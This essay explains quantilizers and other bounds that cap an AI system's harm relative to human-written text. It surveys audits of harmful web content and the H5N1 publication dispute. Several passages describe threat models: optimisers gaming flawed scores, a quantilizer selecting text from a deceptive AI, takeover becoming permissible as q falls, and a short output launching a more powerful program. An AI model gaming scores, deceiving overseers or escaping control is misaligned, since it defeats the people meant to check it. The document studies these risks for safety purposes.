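# Catastrophic harm in human-written text and the limits of safety bounds measured against it

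## What is a harm bound relative to human-written text?

A harm bound relative to human-written text is a guarantee that an AI system's writing will do, on average, no more than a fixed multiple of the harm that people's writing does in the same situation. Designers obtain it by requiring that the system be no more than, say, ten times as likely as a person to produce any given text. The system's expected harm is then at most ten times that of human writing. The idea grew out of AI safety research in the mid-2010s, when the worry was that a system would pursue a badly chosen goal by means nobody foresaw. A system that stays close to what people would do will rarely find such means.

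A relative bound of this kind limits harm to a multiple of some other figure. It doesn't give a figure for the harm itself, which one might reasonably want.

### Why not prove that a text is safe?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They propose instead a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

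This is easy to picture for some machines. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesizer acts through chemistry, and an engineer can specify what it must not make.

Text does harm only when someone reads it, believes it or learns from it, and then acts, perhaps months later and with other people's help. The world model for a writing system therefore has to include its readers, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Their fallback is to have the model list things each person might do, without probabilities, and have the verifier check every one. This keeps the model readable, but any list wide enough to cover all the readers of a chemistry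 lesson includes a reader who uses it to poison someone, and a specification that rules out that outcome also rules out the lesson.

The specification is no easier to write. Suppose it requires that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who gets it. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone has to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so reasonable judges will disagree about whether some people were harmed at all. A measurable proxy for harm may track actual harm well enough in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

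A comparison with human writers avoids most of these difficulties. If a given text does the same harm whoever wrote it, its unpredictable readers affect both sides of the comparison equally, so we don't need to model them. We don't need to define harm either, for a reason explained in the proof.

### The definitions and the proof

For a given situation, such as a question that a user has typed, the *base distribution* p gives the probability p(x) that people, or a model of people, would write the text x. The *harm function* h assigns each text a number h(x), zero or greater, for the harm that the text causes once someone reads it and acts on it. The same text can do different amounts of harm on different occasions, so h(x) is the average over occasions. The *baseline harm* is the expected harm of a text drawn from the base distribution, which is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all texts.

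The system writes text x with probability s(x). It obeys a *ratio cap* of M if s(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every text x. A system that obeys the cap therefore never writes a text that people would never write, meaning one with p(x) = 0.

The *ratio bound* follows in one line:

Σ s(x)·h(x) ≤ Σ M·p(x)·h(x) = M · Σ p(x)·h(x)

The left side is the system's expected harm, and the right side is M times the baseline harm. The inequality holds term by term because s(x) ≤ M·p(x) and h(x) is never negative.

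The bound holds for all such functions h at once, whether h counts deaths or dollars or reflects the judgements of a hypothetical wise committee. This includes the correct function, if there is one, so the designers can leave harm undefined. They do have to check a relation between two probabilities, which is a much smaller task than predicting what a reader will do.

A small example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose people answer a question about investing in three ways, each treated as a single text. With probability 0.9 they give sound advice, which does no harm. With probability 0.0999 they pass on a bad tip, which does 1 unit of harm, and with probability 0.0001 they spread a fraud, which does 1,000 units. The baseline harm is 0.0999 + 0.1, or 0.1999 units. The worst system that a cap of 10 allows never gives sound advice, gives the bad tip with probability 0.999 and spreads the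 fraud with probability 0.001. Its expected harm is 0.999 + 1, or 1.999 units, exactly ten times the baseline. Because this system reaches the bound, the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions.

In the example, one reply in ten thousand supplies half of the baseline harm. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme values are common enough to supply a large part of the average. If the harm of human writing is distributed this way, the baseline harm will come mostly from texts that almost nobody writes.

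The cap restricts a system only on texts that are rare under the base distribution. A cap of 10, for example, restricts only texts with a base probability below one in ten, because ten times any higher probability is more than 1. The cap also has to apply to the whole text, because language models write a word or a piece of a word at a time, and the increases multiply. If each word could be up to twice as probable as under the base distribution, a reply of a hundred words could be up to 2 to the power of 100 times as probable, or about 10 to the power of 30. Caps on separate decisions multiply in the same way, which matters when the harm depends on their combination. If two independent choices each have a cap of 10, the pair is capped only at 100.

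### Three ways to get a cap

The simplest way to meet such a bound is to let people write the text. If a randomly chosen person or a model that reproduces the base distribution exactly answers the question, the system's probabilities are those of the base distribution, so M is 1 and the expected harm equals the baseline harm. But the answers are then only as good as the average human answer, and people want other systems because they want better answers.

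A *quantilizer* improves on the average text by a controlled amount. It ranks all texts by a score that rates how well each one serves the purpose at hand, then collects them from the top until their total probability under the base distribution is q. It then picks one of the collected texts at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base distribution. With q = 0.1, the system writes like a person on one of their best days in ten, as judged by the score.

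That last step caps the ratio at 1/q. It changes the probability of each text inside the collection from p(x) to p(x)/q, so that the total is 1 again, and sets the probability of each text outside it to zero. A text that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is never more than p(x)/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this cap as a lemma and notes that the quantilizer imitates people at q = 1. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a pure optimiser, choosing the highest-scoring text that people have any chance of writing.

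The third method, *best-of-n* selection, draws n texts from the base distribution, scores them and outputs the one with the highest score. A text can only win if it is drawn. Its chance of being drawn is p(x) each time, so by the union bound its chance of being drawn at least once in n draws is at most n·p(x). (The union bound says that the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.) Hence s(x) ≤ n·p(x), and the cap is n, however the texts are scored. When the highest-scoring text is rare, this bound is only a slight overestimate. If that text has a probability of one in a million, the best of a hundred draws will be that text with a probability of 0.00009999..., and the bound is 0.0001.

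Best-of-ten and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same cap and behave similarly. But about 35 per cent of the time, none of the ten draws falls in the top tenth, and best-of-ten then outputs something the quantilizer never would. Best-of-n has the practical advantage that a programmer with a model to draw from and a score can implement it in an afternoon.

It is less settled how to build quantilizers in the strict sense. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train one is an open problem. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a quantilizer that draws on a generative model and concludes that the gain in capability is small relative to the loss of safety. The arithmetic supports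 this conclusion, since each halving of q doubles the permitted harm but adds only one bit of selection. Picking from the top thousandth therefore gives about ten bits and a cap of 1,000. Jermyn expects that a developer who wants a more capable system would do better to train a bigger model for longer.

All three methods inherit any error in the base distribution. Carey raises this problem about his own experiments, where the programs learned from samples of human behaviour without access to the underlying distribution. If a model of human writing is fifty times as likely as people are to produce some text, a system that imitates the model faithfully has a ratio of 50 relative to people on that text. Also, not every method of staying close to human text caps the ratio. Developers often penalise KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another on average, but limiting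 an average doesn't cap the ratio for any single text.

### What Taylor proved

Jessica Taylor invented the quantilizer and first posted about it in September 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her article, explains the motive with the example of a program told to make money on the stock market. If its goal includes nothing else, the program has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor proposed picking at random from the best few per cent of some set of actions, weighted, for instance, by how likely a person is to take them. An action that looks bizarre by human standards then stays improbable, however well it scores.

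Her first result is the ratio bound for this case. The expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. Her second result is that if nothing is known about the cost except its average under the base distribution, no strategy with an equally good guarantee can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

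The argument for optimality shows that a guarantee covering every harm function requires the cap. Suppose a system breaks the cap on even one text x, so that s(x) is more than M·p(x). If x is the only harmful text and its harm is 1/p(x), then the baseline harm is exactly 1, and the system's expected harm is s(x)/p(x), which is more than M. The system therefore breaks the bound for this harm function, and if nobody knows the true harm function, it might be this one.

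The second step is to maximize the system's score under the cap. The system should put as much probability as the cap allows on the best text, then on the next best, and so on until no probability is left. A quantilizer with q = 1/M does this.

The first step also shows the problem with a system that always outputs the single highest-scoring text. If people would write that text once in a trillion times, the ratio of the system's probability to theirs is a trillion. Carey points out that adding a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the score need not help, because a program that picks the one action with the highest total still puts all its probability on that action. If the actions form a continuum, each has a probability of zero under the base distribution, and the possible loss is unlimited.

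Carey restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that makes its premises easier to see. He splits the true value of an action into an explicit score that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and the average hidden loss in the human demonstrations is at most k, then a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit score minus k/q.

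He also works out what happens if the hidden part can be positive, up to some limit c. The bound on the hidden loss rises by (1−q)·c/q, because benefits in some of the demonstrations can mask losses in others. If k is 1 and q is 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 when there are no hidden benefits. If hidden benefits can go up to 9, the limit rises to 91, because people may be doing a good deal of damage that their good deeds offset in the average, and a quantilizer might reproduce the damage tenfold without the good deeds. With no upper limit on hidden benefits, there is no guarantee for any q below 1. The harm function therefore has to count harm alone. A "net harm" that lets useful texts offset dangerous ones would make human writing look safer and would invalidate the proof.

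Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the explicit score was a flawed stand-in for the true one. A car had to get out of a valley, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and a player had to win at video pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three, programs trained purely to maximise the explicit score gamed it and did badly on the true score, while the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much worse than people a quantilizer can be but does not guarantee that it will be better. The tasks are also games, with a few hundred or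 a few thousand recorded human attempts to learn from, so it would be rash to infer much from them about systems that write.

### The assumption about human writing

The results so far convert a figure for baseline harm into a figure for the system's harm, but they take the baseline figure as given. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018), which extends Taylor's work to sequences of decisions, assumes an unknown cost whose average is at most 1 under some reference distribution, such as the choices people make. Carey takes k as given. Neither measures the baseline figure, since a theorem doesn't require it.

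Carey offers a reason to think that k could be small. A good teacher's own conduct should demonstrate whatever the instructions leave out. That is plausible when the designer picks the teachers and watches them at work. It is less plausible for human writing in general, where the teachers are everyone who writes, including swindlers.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. The survey also raises the questions of where "trusted" distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. These questions are easy for apples, partly because a rotten apple can do only limited damage, but the harm from a text has no obvious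 limit. Suppose that one human reply in a billion led to a disaster costing ten billion dollars. The baseline harm from that reply alone would average ten dollars per reply, and a system capped at 100 times the baseline could cause an average of a thousand dollars of harm per reply without violating its guarantee. Whether human writing carries risks like this is an empirical question.

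## What dangerous material does human-written text contain?

People do harm with text in many ways, including libel, bad medical advice, fraud, incitement and technical help towards weapons. A figure for baseline harm has to cover a range from fraud, which is frequent but usually causes limited losses in each case, to useful weapons knowledge, which is rare but could contribute to a catastrophe even through a single piece.

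### Fraud, incitement and weapons

Fraud is the best-documented harm, because victims can count what they lost. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, with reported losses of more than $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is an average of about $39,000 per complaint. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports 72,984 complaints about investment scams, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, puts the losses from them at $8.6 billion. Investment scams therefore averaged about $118,000 per complaint, and made up about 16 per cent of the complaints but nearly half of the losses.

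Still, a swindler cannot take more from a victim than the victim owns or can borrow. A fraud that ruins a bank can do wider damage, but most frauds hurt only the person who paid. The true total is higher than the FBI's because an unknown number of victims never report the crime, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* points out. The loss per message must be far below $39,000, because most scam messages get no reply and a successful fraud can take months of messages and phone calls.

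Manipulation and incitement include hate propaganda, calls for violence and deliberate disinformation. This material is easy to produce in bulk. Pravda, a Moscow-based network, put out 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*). A typical article of this kind probably changes nobody's behaviour. At worst, incitement contributes to mass killing, but it does so alongside many other texts, speeches and events, so it is hard to say how much of the harm any one text caused.

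The gap between past and feared harm from weapons is very wide. The anthrax letters of 2001, which led the US government to set up a biosecurity advisory board, killed five people and infected more than a dozen others. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites estimates that a pandemic form of H5N1 bird flu could kill up to a billion people. Any estimate of the harm from weapons knowledge therefore depends mainly on events that haven't happened.

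### What audits of web text have found

Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and several groups have tried to measure how much of this material is harmful. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, took a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections of web text. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni sort the pages into "safe", "topical" and "toxic". A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or a medical article does, while a toxic page promotes the harm or helps with it. These are the shares of toxic pages:

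| Collection | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual | Illegal activities | Self-inflicted harm | Any toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

The ideological harm category includes health disinformation and political radicalisation. The illegal activities category includes hacking, smuggling and guides to financial fraud. There is no separate category for weapons.

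To check the method, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. GPT-4 Omni caught 79 per cent of the pages that the experts called toxic, and 87 per cent of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worse on the categories closest to incitement, missing 39 per cent of the toxic pages on hate and violence and 43 per cent of those on ideological harm. News reports caused many of the errors on hate and violence, because a page that quotes a hateful statement looks much like a page that makes one. The researchers chose the 491 pages so that every category was well represented. On a random sample of the web, where harmless pages are far more common, a larger share of the flagged pages could be false alarms.

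In a later audit, most of the documents checked were false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that scores documents from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful. In its 500-billion-token collection, 5.5 per cent of documents scored 3 or more. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then rescored 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5. It confirmed only 2.7 per cent as severe and rated 61 per cent as benign. Typical false alarms included source code, search-engine spam and chemical safety data sheets. The team did not check the documents that the classifier had passed, so the audit does not estimate how much harmful text the classifier missed.

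Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist and hateful text in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open English-language training collection. They gave four language models the same three definitions of extremism and asked which documents met at least one. The models flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents each. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked each model's flagged documents and accepted between 217 and 280 per set. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the accepted texts closely. She classed 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech, and most of the rest were news reports, angry political writing or texts that she couldn't place without more context.

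The models had therefore correctly classified about half of the surviving texts as extremist, which gives roughly 100 documents in 200,000, or one in 2,000. Nikolaev and Mattheis call this a lower bound because they had no good way to search the rejected documents for extremist texts that the models had missed. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of such documents.

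These results are hard to reconcile with older ones. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2 to 6 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, 40 to 120 times the rate in *Beyond the pale*. Dolma is a different collection, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions and the classifiers. A designer who wants to know the share of hateful text on the web will therefore find estimates ranging from one in 2,000 to one in 17.

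There is even less data on weapons. The closest thing to an estimate comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to remove text on risky biology from a model's training data. The team compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. This caught 8.42 per cent of about 410 million web documents, or nearly 35 million. But the list includes terms such as "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". When a language model labelled about 75,000 of the flagged documents, it put only about one in nine in the risky category. If those were typical of the flagged documents, the category makes up about 1 per cent of the collection.

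Most of this 1 per cent is not dangerous. The team used the category as a proxy, and the benchmark behind it tests knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Text that would help someone build a weapon must be a small fraction of the category. Anthropic has acknowledged that some dangerous capabilities could be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, so the dangerous text may not even form a separate body.

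A random sample is likely to miss rare dangerous text. If one page in 100 million gave real help towards a weapon, a sample of a million pages would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a page. Altemir Marinas and colleagues similarly point out that small samples can miss rare clusters of toxic text. They built an index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages that returns results for most searches within milliseconds. But a searcher still has to know what to search for, and the most dangerous text might not contain any obvious search terms.

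### Public pages, private messages and answers to questions

All of these audits measure text on the public web, whereas the base distribution in the ratio bound is the distribution of what a person would write. Both differ from human writing in general, though the three are easy to confuse.

A crawl is a distorted sample of what people put on the web. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that a single content farm, a network of sites that publish pages in bulk, supplied 5.32 per cent of the documents in a Slovak collection (1,408,437 of 26,470,482). The farm was almost absent before 2022 but supplied 38.7 per cent of one crawl in 2023. Platforms distort the sample in the other direction by removing material. Nikolaev and Mattheis found no jihadist propaganda among the texts they read closely, and suggest that platforms' strict rules on it may be the reason.

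People also write emails, private chats, laboratory notebooks and classified reports. Web audits can find guides to fraud, but they miss classified work on weapons and most fraudulent messages, which swindlers send to their victims and have no reason to publish. The public web could therefore look much safer than human writing as a whole, and web audits cannot measure the difference.

The probability that people would write a text in reply to a particular question can differ enormously from the text's share of the web. Suppose one web page in ten million explains how to make a certain poison. If somebody asks how to make it on a chemistry forum, perhaps one reply in a hundred explains it, because people tend to answer what they are asked. Under a ratio cap of 10, a system could give the explanation up to one time in ten. A designer who took the base probability from the web would have expected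 at most one time in a million. If somebody asks how to boil an egg, practically nobody replies with a recipe for poison, so the cap is much stricter than the web figure suggests.

The probability also depends on who "people" are. A randomly chosen person doesn't know how to make the poison and would say so. People who choose to reply on a chemistry forum know more chemistry, and a few of them may enjoy demonstrating that knowledge. The designer has to decide which group the base distribution describes, because a crawl doesn't determine it.

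### Why the share of harmful documents is not baseline harm

An audit can at best estimate the probabilities p(x) used to calculate baseline harm, and only for broad classes of text. The harm h(x) depends on who reads the text, what they could already do without it, and what stops them from acting on it.

Suppose that a collection of a billion documents holds 100,000 copies of a weapons manual whose instructions don't work and one technical paper that is accurate. Each copy of the manual does an average of $1 of harm, mainly through accidents. The paper has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs $10 trillion, so its expected harm is $1 billion. The paper therefore adds $1 to the average harm per document, while the copies of the manual together add $0.0001.

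An audit of a million random documents would find about 100 copies of the manual. It would have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the paper, which does 10,000 times as much expected harm as the manual. The auditors might well conclude that filtering out the manual would remove nearly all the danger.

The one-in-10,000 chance is the weak point in this example. The paper matters only to readers who have almost everything they need and lack just this piece of knowledge, because a reader without a laboratory or training can't use it, and a team with both might have worked out the result for itself. These readers must also want to do harm, get hold of the materials and avoid the police. If these obstacles cut the chance to one in a billion, the paper's expected harm falls to $10,000, or $0.00001 per document, which is less than the manual adds. Whether the paper or the manual is worse thus depends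 on a probability that no classifier can determine from the text.

A scam message can harm a reader who has no equipment or skill. The swindler picks the target, who needs only some trust and a bank account. The expected harm of each message is small, but many people have the means to cause it. This is one reason why records of fraud are far more common than records of catastrophic weapons use.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

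Human-written text includes accurate scientific papers that experts considered too dangerous to publish in full. In 2011 two research teams submitted papers, one to *Science* and one to *Nature*, on changes that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government had set up after the anthrax letters, recommended that the journals leave out the details. Its members feared that the full papers could put dangerous strains within reach of terrorists, and judged that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication", as The Scientist reported.

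The board had never before advised against publishing a paper in full. In 2005 it had considered two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and asked only that the authors explain the public health benefits. Research before the H5N1 work had also raised the problem. NTI describes work from 2006 on genes that make plague bacteria resistant to standard antibiotics. Such work can help researchers design better drugs, but it could also help someone create a plague that existing drugs don't cure. Research of this kind is called *dual-use*. In 2007 the board listed seven types of dual-use research that deserve concern, and the H5N1 work fell under at least two of them.

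The World Health Organization (WHO) convened a meeting on the bird flu papers in February 2012. More than 20 scientists, officials and others took part, and they recommended publishing the papers in full, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Paper Publication Delayed*. Two expert bodies had reached opposite conclusions about the same research within two months. The NSABB later reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, as Richards reports in *Bird Flu Papers to Publish*. One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, then sent the National Institutes of Health a letter criticising the process, which Richards covers in *Flu Review Criticized*. Both journals later published modified papers.

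A paper can deserve publication and still add to the baseline harm. The board weighed possible harm against benefits such as better pandemic preparation, but a harm function has to leave the benefits out, for the reason given in Carey's analysis of hidden benefits. Specialists who concentrated on two papers could not agree whether the danger outweighed the benefits, so it is unlikely that anyone can assign reliable values of h(x) to billions of documents.

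Governments and journals still have no settled way to handle such work. A new US policy on dual-use research was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump rescinded it. That September, publishers and editors met to compare how they identify and manage risky manuscripts, as recorded in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

Web audits are badly suited to finding papers like these. Mendu and colleagues call a page toxic if it promotes harm or intentionally helps with it. A careful virology paper does neither, so their method would probably label it topical or safe. A list of technical terms like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would flag the paper, but it would also flag millions of ordinary biology documents.

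## How can a system that obeys the bound still select rare dangerous text?

A ratio cap doesn't forbid any text that people write, however dangerous. Let the *dangerous set* U contain the texts whose release could lead to a catastrophe, and let p(U) be the probability that a text drawn from the base distribution is one of them. If each text in U can become at most M times as probable, then U as a whole can also become at most M times as probable. The cap therefore allows the system to write dangerous text with a probability of up to M·p(U), or with certainty if M·p(U) is 1 or more.

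Suppose that people write dangerous text one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a cap of 1,000, so it may write such text one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.000001 has a cap of a million, so it may write only dangerous text. Best-of-n selection does almost as badly. If the system draws a million samples, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous, and if that one scores highest, the system outputs it.

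Lowering M reduces the permitted rate of dangerous text only as far as the human rate. M cannot be less than 1, because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1 for both the system and people. If a designer can tolerate dangerous text only once in a billion replies, and people write it once in a million, then even a perfect imitator writes it a thousand times too often.

### When the score favours danger

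A quantilizer reaches the limit only if its score ranks every dangerous text in the top fraction q. Suppose again that q = 0.001 and p(U) is one in a million. If the score has nothing to do with danger, about a thousandth of U falls in the top thousandth of all texts, and the quantilizer writes dangerous text about as often as people do. If half of U falls there, the rate rises to one in 2,000, and if all of it does, to one in 1,000. If none of it does, the quantilizer never writes dangerous text.

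A score can easily favour dangerous text by accident, because most of the qualities that make dangerous text effective also make other text good. A score for instructions that work will rank a correct recipe for a poison above a muddled one. A score for persuasiveness will favour convincing, honest advice, but also a fraudulent letter that persuades a pensioner to empty her account.

In the earlier example of a billion documents, one accurate technical paper added $1 to the average harm per document, far more than 100,000 copies of a useless weapons manual did. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.001 scores texts for technical accuracy, and the paper makes the top thousandth while the manual doesn't. The manual disappears from the output and the paper becomes a thousand times as likely, so the average harm rises to about $1,000 per text. An auditor who counts documents that look dangerous would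 find far fewer than in the original collection.

The designer could instead write a score that ranks dangerous texts lowest. If the score does this reliably, the quantilizer is safe at any q. But then the safety comes from the score, and the cap was meant to protect people when the score is wrong.

### The request and the choice of base distribution

So far p(U) has been a single number, but, as in the earlier example of the poison recipe, it depends on the request and on who replies. Suppose that someone asks for a letter that poses as a bank and gets the reader to send money. Of 10,000 people picked at random, 9,900 would refuse or ignore the request. The other 100 would write something, and 40 of their letters would be convincing. Suppose also that one web page in ten million is a convincing letter of this kind. The designer could take any of three base distributions, and the cap then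 permits a convincing letter with these probabilities:

| Base distribution | Under the base distribution | Cap of 10 | Cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any web text | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| A random person's reply | 0.004 | 0.04 | 1 |
| The reply of someone willing to answer | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The web looks by far the safest choice because dangerous text is so rare there, but useful answers are just as rare. If one web page in ten million explains how to descale a certain kettle, a system with a cap of 10 can answer a question about the kettle at most one time in a million, and has to write about something else the rest of the time. The system needs a cap of ten million to answer every time, and that cap also lets it write the bank letter every time.

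Carey makes a related point about models such as GPT-3 in a short note on the Alignment Forum. A model that continues a prompt in a human-like way works as a quantilizer over all human text, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written that prompt. Fixing the prompt rules out every text that begins differently and makes each remaining text more probable by a factor of one over the prompt's probability. A 20-word prompt in which each word had a one-in-ten chance of coming next has a probability of 10 to the power of −20. Under the bound, a text can then be up to 10 to the power of 20 times as probable as it is among all human text, which is too loose a limit to protect anyone. Carey calls the guarantees very weak.

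A random person's reply is a better base for the bank letter, because most people would refuse to write it. But a random person can't answer most specialist questions. If one person in 5,000 could explain a rare drug interaction correctly, a system that always explains it needs a cap of 5,000. That cap wouldn't restrict the bank letter, since any cap above 250 already permits it every time.

People willing to answer usually know something about the subject, so a small cap is enough for useful replies. With this base, however, a harmful request makes dangerous text much more likely even before the cap applies. Most people who agree to write a fraudulent bank letter don't mind fraud, and a system that imitates them will write a convincing one 40 per cent of the time. A cap of 2.5 is enough to raise this to 100 per cent.

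A model trained on web discussions probably comes closest to the third base, because people who read a request and move on leave no text. The designer could count silence as a reply to bring the base closer to the random person's, but no web archive records how many people saw a question and chose not to answer.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a narrower base, which is what a *good* person would do when attempting the task. The designer would prompt a language model to write as such a person. Jermyn points out that the model might instead write as someone who isn't good but thinks they are, which fits the prompt equally well. The ratio bound then holds relative to a mixture of good and self-deceived people in unknown proportions.

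### Does a quantilizer gain power only by losing safety?

Jermyn's main argument is that a more powerful quantilizer is always more dangerous. A quantilizer with q near 1 does what a random good person would do. Such a person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution, so a designer who lowers q far enough to allow the solution also allows the takeover.

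The designer could ask the model to write as an extremely capable good person instead. This improves the typical reply without lowering q, but capable people can do more damage, even with good intentions. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose valuable invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Lowering q selects for even more capability, so the quantilizer might choose the work of a biologist more able than any now alive, or of a living one having the best insight of their life. It might also select text that no human would write, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn considers this last case very bad and sees no way to rule it out.

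One commenter argues that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't draw on a generative model, not safer than the model itself. On this view, they make sense when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. This seems right, and it answers the objection that quantilizers add no safety to a generative model. The same commenter thinks the risk added by filtering matters less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. For human writing, the two problems are hard to separate, because rare dangerous texts that do little harm at the rate humans write them can become the main danger once a system filters hard.

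Another commenter says that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. Jermyn agrees and doubts that useful limits exist. The ratio bound needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution, which is possible even when costs have no upper limit. Still, a limit on each action's cost is the most obvious way to be sure that the average is finite.

A third commenter suggests raising the standard gradually. The designer asks only for the work of a pretty good biologist, but repeatedly trains the model on its best outputs, so the quality of work it produces for that request rises with each round. Jermyn grants that this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but doesn't find it very comforting, since there could be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous system. The caps from each round also multiply, so if each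 round keeps the better half of the outputs and the model learns them exactly, the cap after ten rounds is 1,024 relative to the original human text.

Taylor had proposed a possible solution, which MIRI describes as "targeted-impact" quantilization. It requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a specified, restricted domain. The aim is to get more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement comes from, because the resulting algorithm seemed to be the same, and asked readers to explain it, but none of the replies did.

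Under some assumptions, a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimiser that can choose only log2(1/q) bits of its output. For q = 0.000001, this is about 20 bits, roughly the information in four random letters.

The limited optimiser can match the quantilizer by searching a fixed list of texts drawn at random from the base distribution. About one text in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so the optimiser will almost certainly find one within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. It can state that text's position in log2(1/q) bits, plus a few more. Conversely, there are about 2^n messages of n bits. If the base distribution gives each of them a probability of about 2^−n, a quantilizer with q at or below that value will pick the best message or something equally good.

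If the equivalence holds, quantilizing is no better than giving an optimiser a very narrow output channel. The well-known weakness of that old proposal is that a short message may be enough to do harm, for instance if it is a command that starts a more powerful program. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its task to an unrestricted optimiser because this would be bizarre under the base distribution. But "bizarre" here only means improbable. If people would write such a command once in a billion times, a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 may write it once in a thousand.

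The second half of the equivalence is doubtful for human writing, because people don't write short programs at random, and most possible short programs have almost no chance of appearing. The first half still applies, and it is enough to create a risk. Twenty bits can pick one book out of a library of a million, and that book may contain complete instructions for a weapon. The bits limit how finely the system can choose, but the book's length and content were already set by its author.

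### Small increases at every token

A cap is much weaker than it looks if the designer applies it to each *token* (a word or a piece of a word) rather than to the whole text. Suppose a check allows each token to be at most 1 per cent more probable than under the base distribution. A text of 1,000 tokens can then be about 21,000 times as probable (1.01 to the power of 1,000). For 10,000 tokens, the factor can reach about 10 to the power of 43.

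This is a worst case, since a token that people would write 99.9 per cent of the time cannot become 1 per cent more probable. But most long texts contain many points where several tokens are plausible. A system could slightly favour a dangerous text at each of these points, and someone comparing the two distributions at any one token would hardly notice. To keep the cap at 10 for a text of 1,000 tokens, the designer would have to limit the average increase to about 0.23 per cent per token.

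Caps on the separate replies in a conversation multiply too. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this multiplication is probably part of the reason.

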